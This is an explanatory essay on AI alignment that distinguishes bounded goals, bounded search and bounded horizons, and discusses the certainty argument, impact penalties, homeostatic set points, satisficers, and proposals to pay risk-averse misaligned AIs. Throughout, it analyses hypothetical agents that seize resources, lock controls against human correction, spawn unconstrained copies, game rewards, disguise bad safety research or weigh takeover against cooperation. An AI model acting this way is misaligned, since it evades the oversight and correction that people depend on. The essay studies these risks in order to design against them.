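# Bounded Goals and Bounded Optimization: How Arguments About AI Alignment Confuse Them

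## What are the three ways to limit an AI agent, and how do they differ?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about some result. Examples include chess programs and language models that repair software on their own. The field of AI alignment studies whether such systems pursue what their makers intend. One old worry in the field is that an agent with an open-ended goal, one that always gains by having more of something, has a reason to keep gathering resources and to resist anyone who would stop it. The natural remedy is to limit the agent, which designers can do in three ways. They can limit the goal, so that a modest success fully achieves it, or they can limit how hard the agent searches for ways to reach the goal or how far ahead it looks.

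It is easy to show something about one of these limits and then draw a conclusion about another. Distinguishing the limits requires a more precise description of what an agent is.

### The parts of an agent

Decision theory describes an agent by the plans open to it, its beliefs about what each plan would lead to, a utility function, and a rule for choosing a plan. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A plan usually has several possible outcomes, so the agent also needs a way to score the plan as a whole. The standard score is expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

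Suppose an agent can take 40 dollars for sure or toss a coin for 100 dollars or nothing. If every dollar adds the same utility, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50, against 40 for the sure money, so the agent tosses. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models towards the cautious choice, using a utility function in which each further dollar adds less than the one before. Up to a constant that affects no choice, the function is 1 − e^(−0.01x) for x dollars. The utility of 40 dollars is then 0.330 and that of 100 dollars is 0.632, so the toss has an expected utility of 0.316 and the agent takes the sure money. A sure offer of about 38 dollars would be as good as the toss. If the offer drops to 5 dollars, with a utility of 0.049, the agent tosses.

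The term "utility function" causes confusion because people use it for different things. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* lists what a person ultimately cares about, how much people prefer one product to another, and code that a program optimizes. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian use the term for the designer's external standard for judging the agent, which the agent itself need not represent. In arguments about AI risk, it usually means the agent's own preferences, whether or not anyone intended them. This last sense is the one that matters for the three limits.

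One model holds all of them. Let P be the set of plans the agent considers. Each plan p in P gets a score:

V(p) = the expected value of U(events up to time T), if the agent follows p

A selection rule D then picks a plan based on the scores. If D always picks the highest-scoring plan, the agent is a maximizer.

- A **limited objective** changes U. Beyond some point, more of the thing pursued adds no utility, or loses some.
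- A **limited search** changes D or P. The agent looks at fewer plans, or does not insist on the best.
- A **limited horizon** changes T. Events after T do not count.

Every real agent's search is limited in a weak sense. Russell and Subramanian contrast a perfectly rational agent, whose behaviour is the best conceivable, with a "bounded-optimal" one, which runs the best program its machine can execute. A chess program that worked through every continuation before moving would lose tournament games on time. A faster machine would let a bounded-optimal agent run better programs. A limit meant to make an agent safe has to hold even when the machine gets faster.

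### One paperclip agent, changed one part at a time

Paperclips are the field's usual example of a harmless product that an agent might go to harmful lengths to make. Suppose an agent runs a small workshop and has three plans, each of which yields no paperclips if it fails.

| Plan | Chance of success | Paperclips by Friday | Paperclips by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine | 90% | 100 | 100 |
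| Run it with a mechanic standing by | 99% | 120 | 120 |
| Borrow money and build factories | 50% | 0 | 1,000,000 |

An agent with no limit except the end of the year has utility equal to the number of paperclips, n, and picks the plan with the highest score. The plans score 90, 118.8 and 500,000, so the agent picks the last one and builds factories.

If we cap the utility at 100 paperclips and change nothing else, the scores become 90, 99 and 50, and the agent hires the mechanic.

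Now the agent has no cap and a different selection rule: it goes down the list and accepts the first plan with an expected yield of at least 95 paperclips. It rejects running the machine, which yields 90, accepts the mechanic, which yields 118.8, and stops before considering the factories. This is close to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, a word that has since gained a second meaning concerned with U. Other limited searches work differently. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions.

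Finally, restore the original rule and move T to Friday. The factories now score zero, and again the agent hires the mechanic.

The three agents do the same thing for different reasons. The agent with the capped goal gains nothing from a hundred-and-first paperclip. The agent with the weaker search would score the factories thousands of times higher than the mechanic, but it has not considered them. The agent with the Friday deadline would build factories if they could deliver by Thursday.

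### The shapes of a utility function

"Limited objective" can refer to several utility curves, which the workshop separates. The last two rows below are not strictly limited objectives, because utility never stops rising, but people often discuss them as if they were.

| Shape | Formula | Run | Mechanic | Factories | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n | 90 | 118.8 | 500,000 | Factories |
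| Cap | min(n, 100) | 90 | 99 | 50 | Mechanic |
| Threshold | 1 if n ≥ 100, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Mechanic |
| Set point | −\|n − 100\| | −10 | −20.8 | −500,000 | Run |
| Concave, bounded | 1 − e^(−n/100) | 0.569 | 0.692 | 0.500 | Mechanic |
| Concave, unbounded | ln(1 + n) | 4.15 | 4.75 | 6.91 | Factories |

A cap and a threshold differ below the target. Ninety-nine paperclips are worth almost everything under the cap and nothing under the threshold.

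With a set point, overshooting also lowers utility, so the agent passes over the mechanic to avoid twenty surplus paperclips. The idea comes from physiology, where an animal eats to bring an internal quantity back to a stable level. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) formalizes it as minimizing the distance from the set point, and distinguishes this from minimizing only the shortfall. An animal that has eaten too much would work to make itself hungrier under the first formula but not under the second. In the workshop, the shortfall version is −max(0, 100 − n), which is the cap with a constant subtracted, so a one-sided set point is equivalent to a cap.

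A utility function is concave when each further unit adds less utility than the one before. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) explains the usual conditions with bread: more bread always adds utility, each new piece adds less, and in the limit a new piece adds nothing. Total utility can still grow without limit under these conditions. If the utility of n paperclips is ln(1 + n), the next paperclip adds roughly 1/n, which shrinks towards zero, but the total eventually exceeds any given number.

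This matters a great deal when the prizes are large. The logarithmic agent would give up an even chance of a trillion paperclips only for a guaranteed million or so. The bounded agent in the table would take a guaranteed 70 paperclips over an even chance of any number.

Thornley and MacAskill build a safety proposal on this property in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They imagine a misaligned AI with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. The AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it for cooperating. A promise of about $394 is then enough to make cooperation the better plan, no matter how much the rebellion would win. If the coefficient 0.01 is ten thousand times smaller, the necessary promise rises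 to about $3.94 million. Both functions are bounded by 1, so knowing that a utility function is bounded doesn't tell us how much the agent would want before the curve flattens.

In some cases, bounded concave utility also restrains an agent less than a cap does. If the factories' chance of success rises from 50% to 70%, the concave agent in the workshop builds them, but the agent with the cap doesn't unless the chance exceeds 99%. The well-known story of the enchanted broomstick that keeps filling a full cauldron raises the question of whether that kind of restraint is enough.

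### What a bounded goal leaves open

Bounding U does not set a horizon. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can press a button once for a reward, and pressing at step t pays 1 − 1/t. The reward is always below 1, so utility is bounded. But with no deadline and no discounting of later rewards, waiting one more step is always better, so no best plan exists, and an agent that kept following this reasoning would never press the button. If T is set to 10, the best plan is to press at step 10 for a reward of 0.9.

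Nor does a bound on U settle how the agent will choose. The best evidence here is an experiment by Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, on small grid-world puzzles in which an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, the agent had three "needs", to explore, to pick things up and to open things. They grew over time, and relieving them paid a reward equal to the drop in a total called the drive, the sum of the squared needs. When one adds these rewards over an episode the intermediate terms cancel:

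(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍ₙ₋₁₎ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

D₀ is the drive at the start and Dₙ is the drive at the end. Each need started at 0.5, so no behaviour could earn more than 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 from relief.

Metoyer then added an action that simply reset the needs to zero. Agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm solved the main puzzle in only 2 of 80 training runs when they had this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. This happened even though agents should gain little from gaming a bounded reward of this kind.

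Metoyer found that the reward did not favor resetting over working. On each of 200 sampled layouts, some route to the goal earned more than the 0.75 available to an agent that never reached it. When the reset action was available, the best route found used it once or twice and then reached the goal. The check assumed a view of the whole grid, which the trained agents lacked, so it does not establish exactly how well they could have done. Still, it suggests that the problem was in the learner rather than the reward. In the model's terms, U was bounded and had its maximum where the designer wanted it, but the trained D did not reach that maximum.

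### A "task" asks for several limits at once

Some proposals combine the limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, defines a "task" as a goal that an agent can achieve completely while working on only a limited region of space, for a limited period, and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible meets none of these conditions. In the model, the bound on space restricts which events count toward U, and the bound on time restricts T. The condition on effort is the most demanding because it rules out any endless series of plans in which each plan takes more effort than the last and scores a little better. Whether such a series exists depends on both U and D.

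In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky goes further and asks that the AI "only want or try to do a bounded amount" at every level of its internal organization. "Want" refers to U and "try" refers to D. The limit has to apply at every level because an agent with a modest overall goal might still contain a component, such as a memory manager, that improves its own performance as far as it can. Yudkowsky describes the general attitude behind limitation as the view that it is better not to run a dangerous search than to run it and rely on its returning the right answer. This is a reason to limit D and P even when the agent's goal is already modest.

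### Is the distinction only notation?

A serious objection is that the limits can be rewritten as one another. Russell and Subramanian write that a deadline is mainly a constraint on the utility function, rather than part of the environment, because actions after the deadline have no effect on utility. They treat thinking time in a similar way, by subtracting a fixed amount of utility for each unit of time that passes. A maximizer with that utility function will stop deliberating early, much as an agent with a limited search would. T therefore becomes part of U, and D seems to as well.

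In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah points out that the same move can describe any agent as a maximizer. If the utility function assigns 1 to whatever action the agent would in fact take in its situation and 0 to every other action, the agent maximizes utility perfectly. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, AI Impacts' reply to Shah, grants the point and illustrates it with a creature that only twitches.

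Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a theorem. They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner" that converts rewards into behaviour, which is nearly the split between U and D. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The same behaviour fits a planner that greedily pursues a reward, one that greedily avoids the opposite reward, and one that ignores rewards and just acts that way. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because absurd splits like these are among the simplest. Someone who watches the workshop agent hire a mechanic therefore cannot deduce whether its goal or its search is limited.

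All of that is correct, but it only settles how to describe what an agent does now. People want limits on AI agents because the agents will improve. Suppose the workshop agents improve in one of three ways: they learn to build factories with 99.9% reliability; they find a new plan, at the bottom of the list, to seize every wire mill in town, with a 90% chance of 50,000 paperclips by Friday; or they get better at thinking of high-yield plans early, so that the factories now head the list.

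| Agent | Factories become reliable | Wire mills become available | Factories head the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited objective (cap at 100) | **Factories** | Mechanic | Mechanic |
| Limited search (first plan scoring 95) | Mechanic | Mechanic | **Factories** |
| Limited horizon (Friday) | Mechanic | **Wire mills** | Mechanic |

Each improvement defeats a different limit. Moving the Friday deadline into U changes nothing in the bottom row, and the deadline is still a limited horizon because it still limits which events count. Writing a dislike of effort into U does make a difference, because an agent that maximizes paperclips minus effort has a reason to look for plans whose effort isn't counted, such as getting somebody else to do the work. An agent that takes the first adequate plan might come across such a plan but has no reason to look for it. Shah's all-purpose utility function has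 to be inferred from the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't help predict what a better planner would do with the agent's current goal.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the corresponding point about trained AI systems. One system might want high scores, another might want long-term power and see high scores as the way to get it, and a third might have only habits that happened to score well. All three behave alike in training. After deployment, the system that wants power has a reason to disable its overseers, while the one with only habits probably does not.

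Dhoot and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small scale. They compared models trained on a written description of a risk-averse character with models trained directly on a benchmark's multiple-choice gambles. Both kinds learned to pick cautious options from a menu. When the models could instead divide a budget freely, the benchmark-trained ones often followed their training template and staked everything on the gamble. Across a set of such altered tests, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the benchmark-trained versions. With two Gemma models, the benchmark-trained versions did as well or better, so the results don't show that either method is better in general. A new question format is also a much smaller change than a gain in capability.

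A weakness of the reply to the objection is that it assumes an agent has a U, a D and a T that stay fixed while something else improves. We can check this in a program written with separate parts. In a trained neural network, nobody has labelled the parts, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that we cannot identify them from behaviour alone. Any claim that a network has a modest goal rather than a weak search therefore needs further assumptions or an examination of the network's internals. Training may also change more than one part at once. When Dhoot and colleagues trained their four models to be risk-averse about resources, all four also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

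## If a goal can be fully achieved, will the agent stop?

In Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. A full cauldron can't get any fuller, but a maximizer with this goal can keep acting because it chooses the plan most likely to result in a full cauldron, and that probability can nearly always go up a little. The capped paperclip agent likewise hired a mechanic to raise its chance of success from 90% to 99%. It would have hired a second mechanic if doing so had raised the chance a little further at no cost.

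### The certainty argument

In *AI Alignment*, the slides of a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote out the broomstick's program. Utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program calculates the expected utility of each available action and outputs the action with the highest. Since utility can only be 1 or 0, expected utility equals the probability that the cauldron is full, so an action with a 99.99% chance of filling it ranks above one with a 99.9% chance.

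The slides list this as the second of two difficulties. The first is that Mickey cares about things the program leaves out. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a human's utility function also subtracts 10 if the workshop floods and 1,000 if someone dies, and adds 0.2 if the result is funny. Someone with that utility function would also gain 0.0009 from raising the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%, but would refuse the extra water if it carried more than a 0.009% chance of a flood, because the expected loss would then exceed the gain (0.00009 × 10 = 0.0009). The broomstick keeps pouring because its utility function has no term for flooding.

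Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing, but if turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it even slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected utility. More generally, according to the entry, an agent would use up all the energy it can reach if for every plan there is a better one that uses one more erg, a tiny unit of energy. This can happen even when utility has a ceiling, because expected utility can keep rising without reaching 1, as in the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

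The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considers an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. Even after it seems to have made them, it might have miscounted, or its memory of making them might be false. It therefore has a use for more counting equipment, and for more computers to work out whether that equipment is reliable. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion". The damage comes from everything the AI builds to be sure of its count, not from surplus paperclips, which would violate its goal.

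The argument doesn't require a large number. Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 12* (2014), restate it with ten paperclips. But Bostrom allowed that an AI might stop if it had a special kind of motivation system, or if its goal included a penalty for wide-ranging effects on the world. His claim is therefore narrower than it sounds in retellings. It is that making a goal modest doesn't give a maximizer a reason to stop.

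### How many checks are worth making?

Suppose the workshop agent has finished an order. Its utility is 1 if the order is right and 0 if it is wrong, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that something is wrong. Each time it checks and repairs its work, it halves whatever chance of failure remains. After k checks that chance is

0.1 × (1/2)^k

| Check | Chance of failure afterwards | Utility gained | Gain minus a cost of 0.001 |
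|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.0125 | 0.0115 |
| 4 | 0.625% | 0.00625 | 0.00525 |
| 5 | 0.313% | 0.00313 | 0.00213 |
| 6 | 0.156% | 0.00156 | 0.00056 |
| 7 | 0.078% | 0.00078 | −0.00022 |

If the agent loses no utility by checking, each check raises its expected utility and it never stops. If each check subtracts 0.001 units of utility, the agent stops after six and accepts the remaining risk of failure.

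The cost stops the agent, but such a small cost is enough because of the ceiling. All further checks together can add at most 0.1 to expected utility, so each new check soon adds very little. If the cost falls to a millionth, the agent makes 16 checks, and at a billionth it makes 26. That is rather mild behaviour for an agent whose checks have almost no cost. But the example assumes that the 26th check works as well as the first and does no more damage. If the 26th check meant covering a county with computers, the agent would stop too late to prevent the damage.

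### Where the argument can fail

The agent keeps acting forever only if effort has no downside for it, no other goal competes for its resources, acting carries no risk, and its beliefs never reach certainty.

The premise about certainty is the hardest to attack. An agent that updates its probabilities in the standard way can't remove all doubt with evidence that it might also have seen if it had failed. For example, a broken camera might show a full cauldron when the cauldron isn't full. Real computers round their numbers, so in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic the chance of success in the example becomes exactly 1 after 51 checks. But a program that stored the chance of failure instead could track it for more than a thousand checks, so it would be strange to rely on rounding. Certainty wouldn't by itself make the agent stop, either. If stopping and checking again both score exactly 1, a maximizer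 is indifferent between them, and its choice depends on how its program breaks ties.

Competing goals can give an agent a reason to stop checking a finished task, but only some kinds solve the problem. A person who has filled a cauldron moves on because they have other things to do, and an AI with several goals would also have other uses for its time. But if its goals are to make 100 paperclips and 100 staples, it will work until both look finished and then have nothing left to do except check them. An open-ended second goal, such as making as many staples as possible, would draw resources away from checking paperclips, but it would also bring back the problem that the limit was meant to solve. A competing goal helps when leaving things alone serves it better, as with Mickey's wish for a dry workshop. Designers then have to work out everything they want the agent to leave alone, which was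 Yudkowsky's first difficulty.

The premise about risk probably matters most in practice, because drastic measures tend to provoke people. Let p be the chance that the goal fails if the agent simply stops, and r the chance that it fails if the agent seizes resources to protect it. Stopping has an expected utility of 1 − p and seizing has 1 − r, so seizing is better only if

r < p

After six checks, p is about 0.16%. To justify taking over a data centre to run more checks, an agent would have to be more than 99.8% sure that nobody would respond by wrecking its paperclips. An agent about as capable as a person couldn't be that sure, but a vastly more capable one might be, and then the argument applies again.

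The inequality also shows that the danger from an agent with a ceiling depends less on how many paperclips it wants than on how likely it is to lose them. The agent's remaining doubt about whether it has finished the job is tiny, but the chance that something later undoes the job may not be. Suppose the goal is for 100 paperclips to stay in a bin for 50 years, and each year there is a 1% chance that somebody takes one. The chance of failure is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, so the agent would accept a 30% risk of disaster to rule out theft. A deadline would shorten the exposure, but deadlines have their own problems.

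### Making effort and impact costly

If a penalty of 0.001 per check is enough to stop the agent, designers could build one into its utility function. But a maximizer will look for ways around the penalty, just as it looks for ways to fill cauldrons. With six checks, the workshop agent has an expected utility of 1 − 0.0016 − 0.006, or about 0.992. Suppose it could instead tell a contractor to make a thousand checks, and that giving this one instruction carried a penalty of 0.001. That plan scores about 0.999. The agent prefers it, even though it involves far more checks, because the penalty applies only to the agent's own work.

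A penalty on impact is meant to count the contractor's work as well. Yudkowsky considers two definitions of impact in the slides. The first is the number of things in the world that the agent's actions affect. This works while the agent has a crude picture of the world, but once it learns about gravity, it realizes that every particle affects every other, so all actions have the same enormous impact. The second definition measures how far each particle ends up from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. An agent that cured a patient's cancer would then have a reason to make sure that the patient died anyway. And because weather is chaotic, any action eventually moves the air about, so the penalty wouldn't deter the agent from putting the oxygen wherever it likes.

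Better definitions may exist, but Arbital describes a problem that most of them would still have. An agent that maximizes a score with an impact term will try to get the twentieth decimal place of its impact down to zero, which puts a lot of optimization pressure on any small mistake in the definition. The entry therefore recommends combining a small, clearly achievable goal with an impact penalty and a selection rule that doesn't push either of them to extremes. The first two change U, while the third limits the search.

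### Does a set point do better than a cap?

With a set point, going too far lowers utility, which seems to give the agent a reason to hold back. Suppose an agent has to keep a storeroom at 20 degrees, and its utility is minus the squared difference between the temperature x and 20. Let m be the average temperature that a plan would produce. The expected loss is then

E[(x − 20)²] = (m − 20)² + Var(x)

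The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far off the plan is on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the temperature scatters around its average. The formula comes from writing x − 20 as (x − m) + (m − 20), squaring it, and taking the average. The cross term disappears because x − m is zero on average.

Overheating the room to an average of 22 degrees adds 4 to the loss, so the agent has no reason to do that, but it always has a reason to reduce the variance. Suppose it adjusts the heating until the average reading of n thermometers is exactly 20, and each thermometer has an independent error with a variance of 1. The variance of the room's true temperature is then 1/n. The expected loss is 1 with one thermometer, 0.01 with a hundred, and 0.0001 with ten thousand.

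If thermometers are free, the agent always has reason to add another. At a cost of 0.001 each it installs 32, and at a millionth each it installs 1,000. This growth is much worse than in the example with checks, where an equal fall in cost added only ten checks. Real thermometers share some of their errors, for instance when they hang on the same draughty wall, so the thousandth would be worth less than the 1/n formula implies. The agent would then look for better kinds of thermometer.

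Guarding the set point can reduce the expected loss even more than measuring it accurately. A 1% chance that a power cut will leave the room ten degrees too cold adds 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the expected loss, as much as relying on a single thermometer. A backup generator would remove this loss. A 10% chance that somebody will turn the heating down to 15 degrees adds 2.5, so a lock on the controls is worth more to the agent than perfect thermometers. Squaring the deviations makes this problem worse because it gives rare, large disturbances a lot of weight.

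A target range is safer than a single point, though the agent still has a reason to install the lock. Suppose the agent loses 1 if the temperature is more than one degree away from 20, and otherwise loses nothing. If the errors follow a bell curve, it installs 10 thermometers when it loses 0.001 for each one, and 23 when it loses a millionth for each. With the single-point target, it installed 32 and 1,000.

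### The case for homeostatic objectives

Roland Pihlakas defends set points in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025). Homeostasis is the process by which organisms keep quantities such as body temperature within a healthy range. Pihlakas argues that most discussions of AI risk assume an agent that keeps increasing one quantity forever, whereas organisms balance many needs, and too much of something can be as bad for them as too little. An agent built this way would make about a hundred paperclips and then sit idle until one of its needs drifted out of range.

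The proposal depends on having several objectives. Pihlakas suggests using a weighted sum of the squared deviations from all the set points. One deviation of 4 adds 16 to the sum, while four deviations of 1 add only 4 in total, so the agent attends to whichever need it has neglected most. For example, eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. The formula can include safety in the same way, with a set point of zero for the number of people harmed and further terms for disturbing the environment or reducing human autonomy. Pihlakas also wants the agent to expect people to change its set points, which would give it less reason to plan far ahead or to lock the controls.

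Pihlakas even anticipates a form of the certainty argument in the post, noting that an AI with a very strong safety constraint might devote the universe's resources to verifying that it had never caused any harm. Pihlakas proposes giving the checks diminishing returns. That isn't enough by itself. Both the checks and the thermometers above had diminishing returns, and the agent stopped only when adding more had a downside, which here would have to come from the other objectives.

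Whether adding objectives makes an agent stop depends on what those objectives are. The formula for bias and variance applies to each set point separately, so each one gives the agent some variance to reduce. An agent with two storerooms and 100 thermometers puts 50 in each, for a total loss of 0.04. With 1,000 thermometers it puts 500 in each and the loss falls to 0.004, so adding a second room doesn't make the agent want fewer thermometers. An objective to keep its total use of resources low would. Pihlakas's terms for low impact and human autonomy are the right kind of objective, but most of the safety then comes from those terms, and designers have to define them well enough that a maximizer can't exploit flaws in the definitions.

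A commenter on the post raised a related objection about an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also lazy, in that it mildly dislikes every thought and action. It won't build a fortress around the bin, but it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness, which takes little effort and leaves the copy to build the fortress. Pihlakas accepted that this could happen, but replied that making the copy has a downside for the original agent, which should have to answer for what the copy does, and that an agent with many objectives would care about the copy's side effects. Pihlakas presents homeostasis as only one of several properties that a safe agent needs, and the objection doesn't refute that claim.

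A system also might not adopt the set points its designers choose. In *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026), language models asked to keep a quantity stable over many steps sometimes went far past their stated targets.

### Why a thermostat is harmless

A household thermostat has a set point and won't buy a generator to maintain it, but this doesn't show that set points make a system safe. The thermostat only compares the temperature with a number and switches the heating on or off. It has no information about power cuts or burglars, and it doesn't compare plans. In the model from the previous section, P contains two actions and D is a fixed rule.

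A thermostat's inability to plan, not its set point, keeps it from seeking extra resources. A heater whose switch is jammed on has no temperature at which to stop, so it produces as much heat as it can. It may overheat the house or even burn it down, but it won't try to get a second heater. An agent that can plan, given a set point of 20 degrees, has a reason to lock the controls so that nobody changes the setting, and to get a generator in case the power fails.

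Animals fall somewhere in between. Hunger has something like a set point, and many animals stop eating when they are full, as Pihlakas says. But squirrels also bury nuts for the winter, and people have built granaries and gone to war over farmland. The better animals are at planning, the more they can do to make sure they will have enough food next year.

### What a ceiling does achieve

The certainty argument is about the last few per cent of the available utility, but a ceiling makes a large difference over the rest of the range.

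Suppose an agent's utility lies between 0 and 1 and its current expected value is u. However large the prize, it will accept a gamble that might leave it with nothing only if the chance of winning is greater than u. After six checks, the workshop agent would need a chance of more than 99.8%. An agent with 100 paperclips and no ceiling on its utility would stake them all on a one-in-a-million chance of more than 100 million paperclips, and promising it a bigger prize could always offset doubts that the prize existed. The ceiling also limits what an agent can gain from seizing resources. In the inequality above, a successful seizure could add at most p. Without a ceiling, the gain could be as large as the universe allows, so a small chance of success would be enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

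This protection covers only gains. To limit how much the agent cares about losses, utility also needs a lower bound, which some proposals don't include. Forethought's example of a risk-averse AI has the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w) for wealth of w dollars, so its utility can never exceed 1, however rich it becomes. But a debt of $1,000 gives it a utility of about −22,000. Removing a one-in-ten-thousand chance of that debt raises its expected utility by about 2.2, which is more than it would gain by going from no money to unlimited wealth.

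Thornley and MacAskill warn that a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a truly terrible future. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of unconstrained welfare maximization. They also consider an AI that attempts a takeover because controlling the world would make the future less variable. In their analysis, paying the AI slightly more is enough to outweigh that motive.

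### Cheap wants and the payments that could satisfy them

The main practical use of ceilings in recent work is to show that an agent that gains little from vast resources may settle for a small amount. Forethought compares two misaligned AIs, each with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. The first AI's utility rises in proportion to its resources, so humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. The second, the risk-averse AI described earlier, would settle for a promise of about $394, even if it put the chance of payment at only 51%. Paid out over time, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. A rival couldn't outbid this offer even by promising the whole universe, if the AI thought the rival had a 50% chance of paying.

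More risk aversion can make an AI less willing to cooperate. Suppose the AI could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for its 51% chance of $394. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.094 and cooperating has 0.500, so the AI cooperates. With a coefficient of 0.1, stealing has 0.626 and cooperating has 0.510, so the AI steals. No payment is enough for an AI that thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. The authors accept this limit and hope that deals with earlier, less powerful AIs will help researchers align later ones.

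Forethought suggests training AIs to have such preferences by offering them real gambles, such as a choice between $4 for sure and a 50% chance of $10, rewarding the choice that fits the intended utility function, and then letting them spend their winnings. With the exponential function, trainers can grade the AI's choice without knowing how much money it has or expects to have. Adding c dollars to every outcome multiplies each e^(−0.01w) by the same constant, e^(−0.01c), which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

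Results so far are mixed. The written character descriptions used by Dhoot and colleagues made models more cautious, but one of the two Gemma models was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. Thornley and MacAskill report that in early experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. However, the models were only answering questions about enormous prizes, and nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real chance to take over the world.

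Another approach is to find out what an AI already wants and provide it if doing so is easy. Alex Mallen describes this in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). Training may leave an AI with a desire for high scores, which its developers didn't intend but could easily satisfy. They could promise to compute a training update with the maximum reward after each task, and never deploy the updated model. Mallen compares such desires to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person, though it isn't a moral motive. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat.

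Under the proposed procedure, developers first choose a level of satisfaction, such as 99%. They then look for a cheap reward that the AI values as much as a gamble with a 99% chance of its favourite cheap outcome and a 1% chance of a neutral one, such as no payment. They give it this reward after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and they may add a small bonus for good work. In theory, an AI whose desires are all cheap to satisfy would not attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep giving the reward. If it is 90% confident, the threshold is about 89%.

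Satisfying these desires might also improve the AI's work. An AI that cares about its score has a reason to make bad safety research look good. Guaranteeing the score would remove that reason and give any genuine wish to help more influence. But if the desire for a high score was what kept the AI trying after its code had failed ten times, a satisfied AI might give up sooner. Developers could train it to work harder, but it might adapt to the training and no longer find the guaranteed score satisfying.

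The most serious drawback is that the AI may want other things too. Mallen describes an AI whose motives are 90% desires that take few resources to satisfy and 10% ambitious ones. Once the developers have satisfied the first kind, the ambitious desires have much more influence over what the AI does, although it still has a reason to avoid getting caught because it could lose its rewards. The 89% threshold doesn't apply to those ambitious desires, and an overconfident AI could wrongly judge that its chances exceed the threshold. It might also doubt the developers' promise, since they control most of what it sees.

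Developers first have to learn what the AI wants, which Mallen considers the biggest obstacle at present. When Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for doing the task well, and Mallen paid the money.

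## Does a satisficer have a modest goal or a modest search, and does it stay that way?

People use "satisficer" for two kinds of agent. One accepts the first good-enough plan it finds, which limits how it chooses and lets it stop where a maximizer would keep checking its work. The other is a maximizer whose utility has a ceiling, which limits its goal.

### Two agents with one name

Each agent has a number c. A capped-utility maximizer cuts off the utility of every outcome at c and picks the plan with the highest average:

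E[min(U, c)]

An expected-utility satisficer takes the average first, and accepts any plan for which

E[U] ≥ c

For long shots, it matters greatly whether an agent applies the limit c before or after averaging. Let utility be the number of paperclips and let c be 9. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considered a gamble with a 10^(−100) chance of 10^101 paperclips. The average is 10 paperclips, so the satisficer accepts. The capped-utility maximizer values the gamble at 9 × 10^(−100) and would much rather have a single paperclip for certain.

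The agents also stop at different points. A plan with a 90% chance of making ten paperclips yields 9 on average, which is enough for the satisficer. The capped-utility maximizer scores the same plan at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and looks for ways to raise the probability of success.

The certainty argument therefore applies to the capped-utility maximizer and not to the satisficer, which can stop before it is certain. But the satisficer lacks the main benefit of a ceiling, which is protection against huge, improbable prizes. Since min(U, c) is never more than U, any plan that gives the capped-utility maximizer its full c also satisfies the satisficer. The gamble shows that a plan can satisfy the satisficer without giving the capped-utility maximizer its full c.

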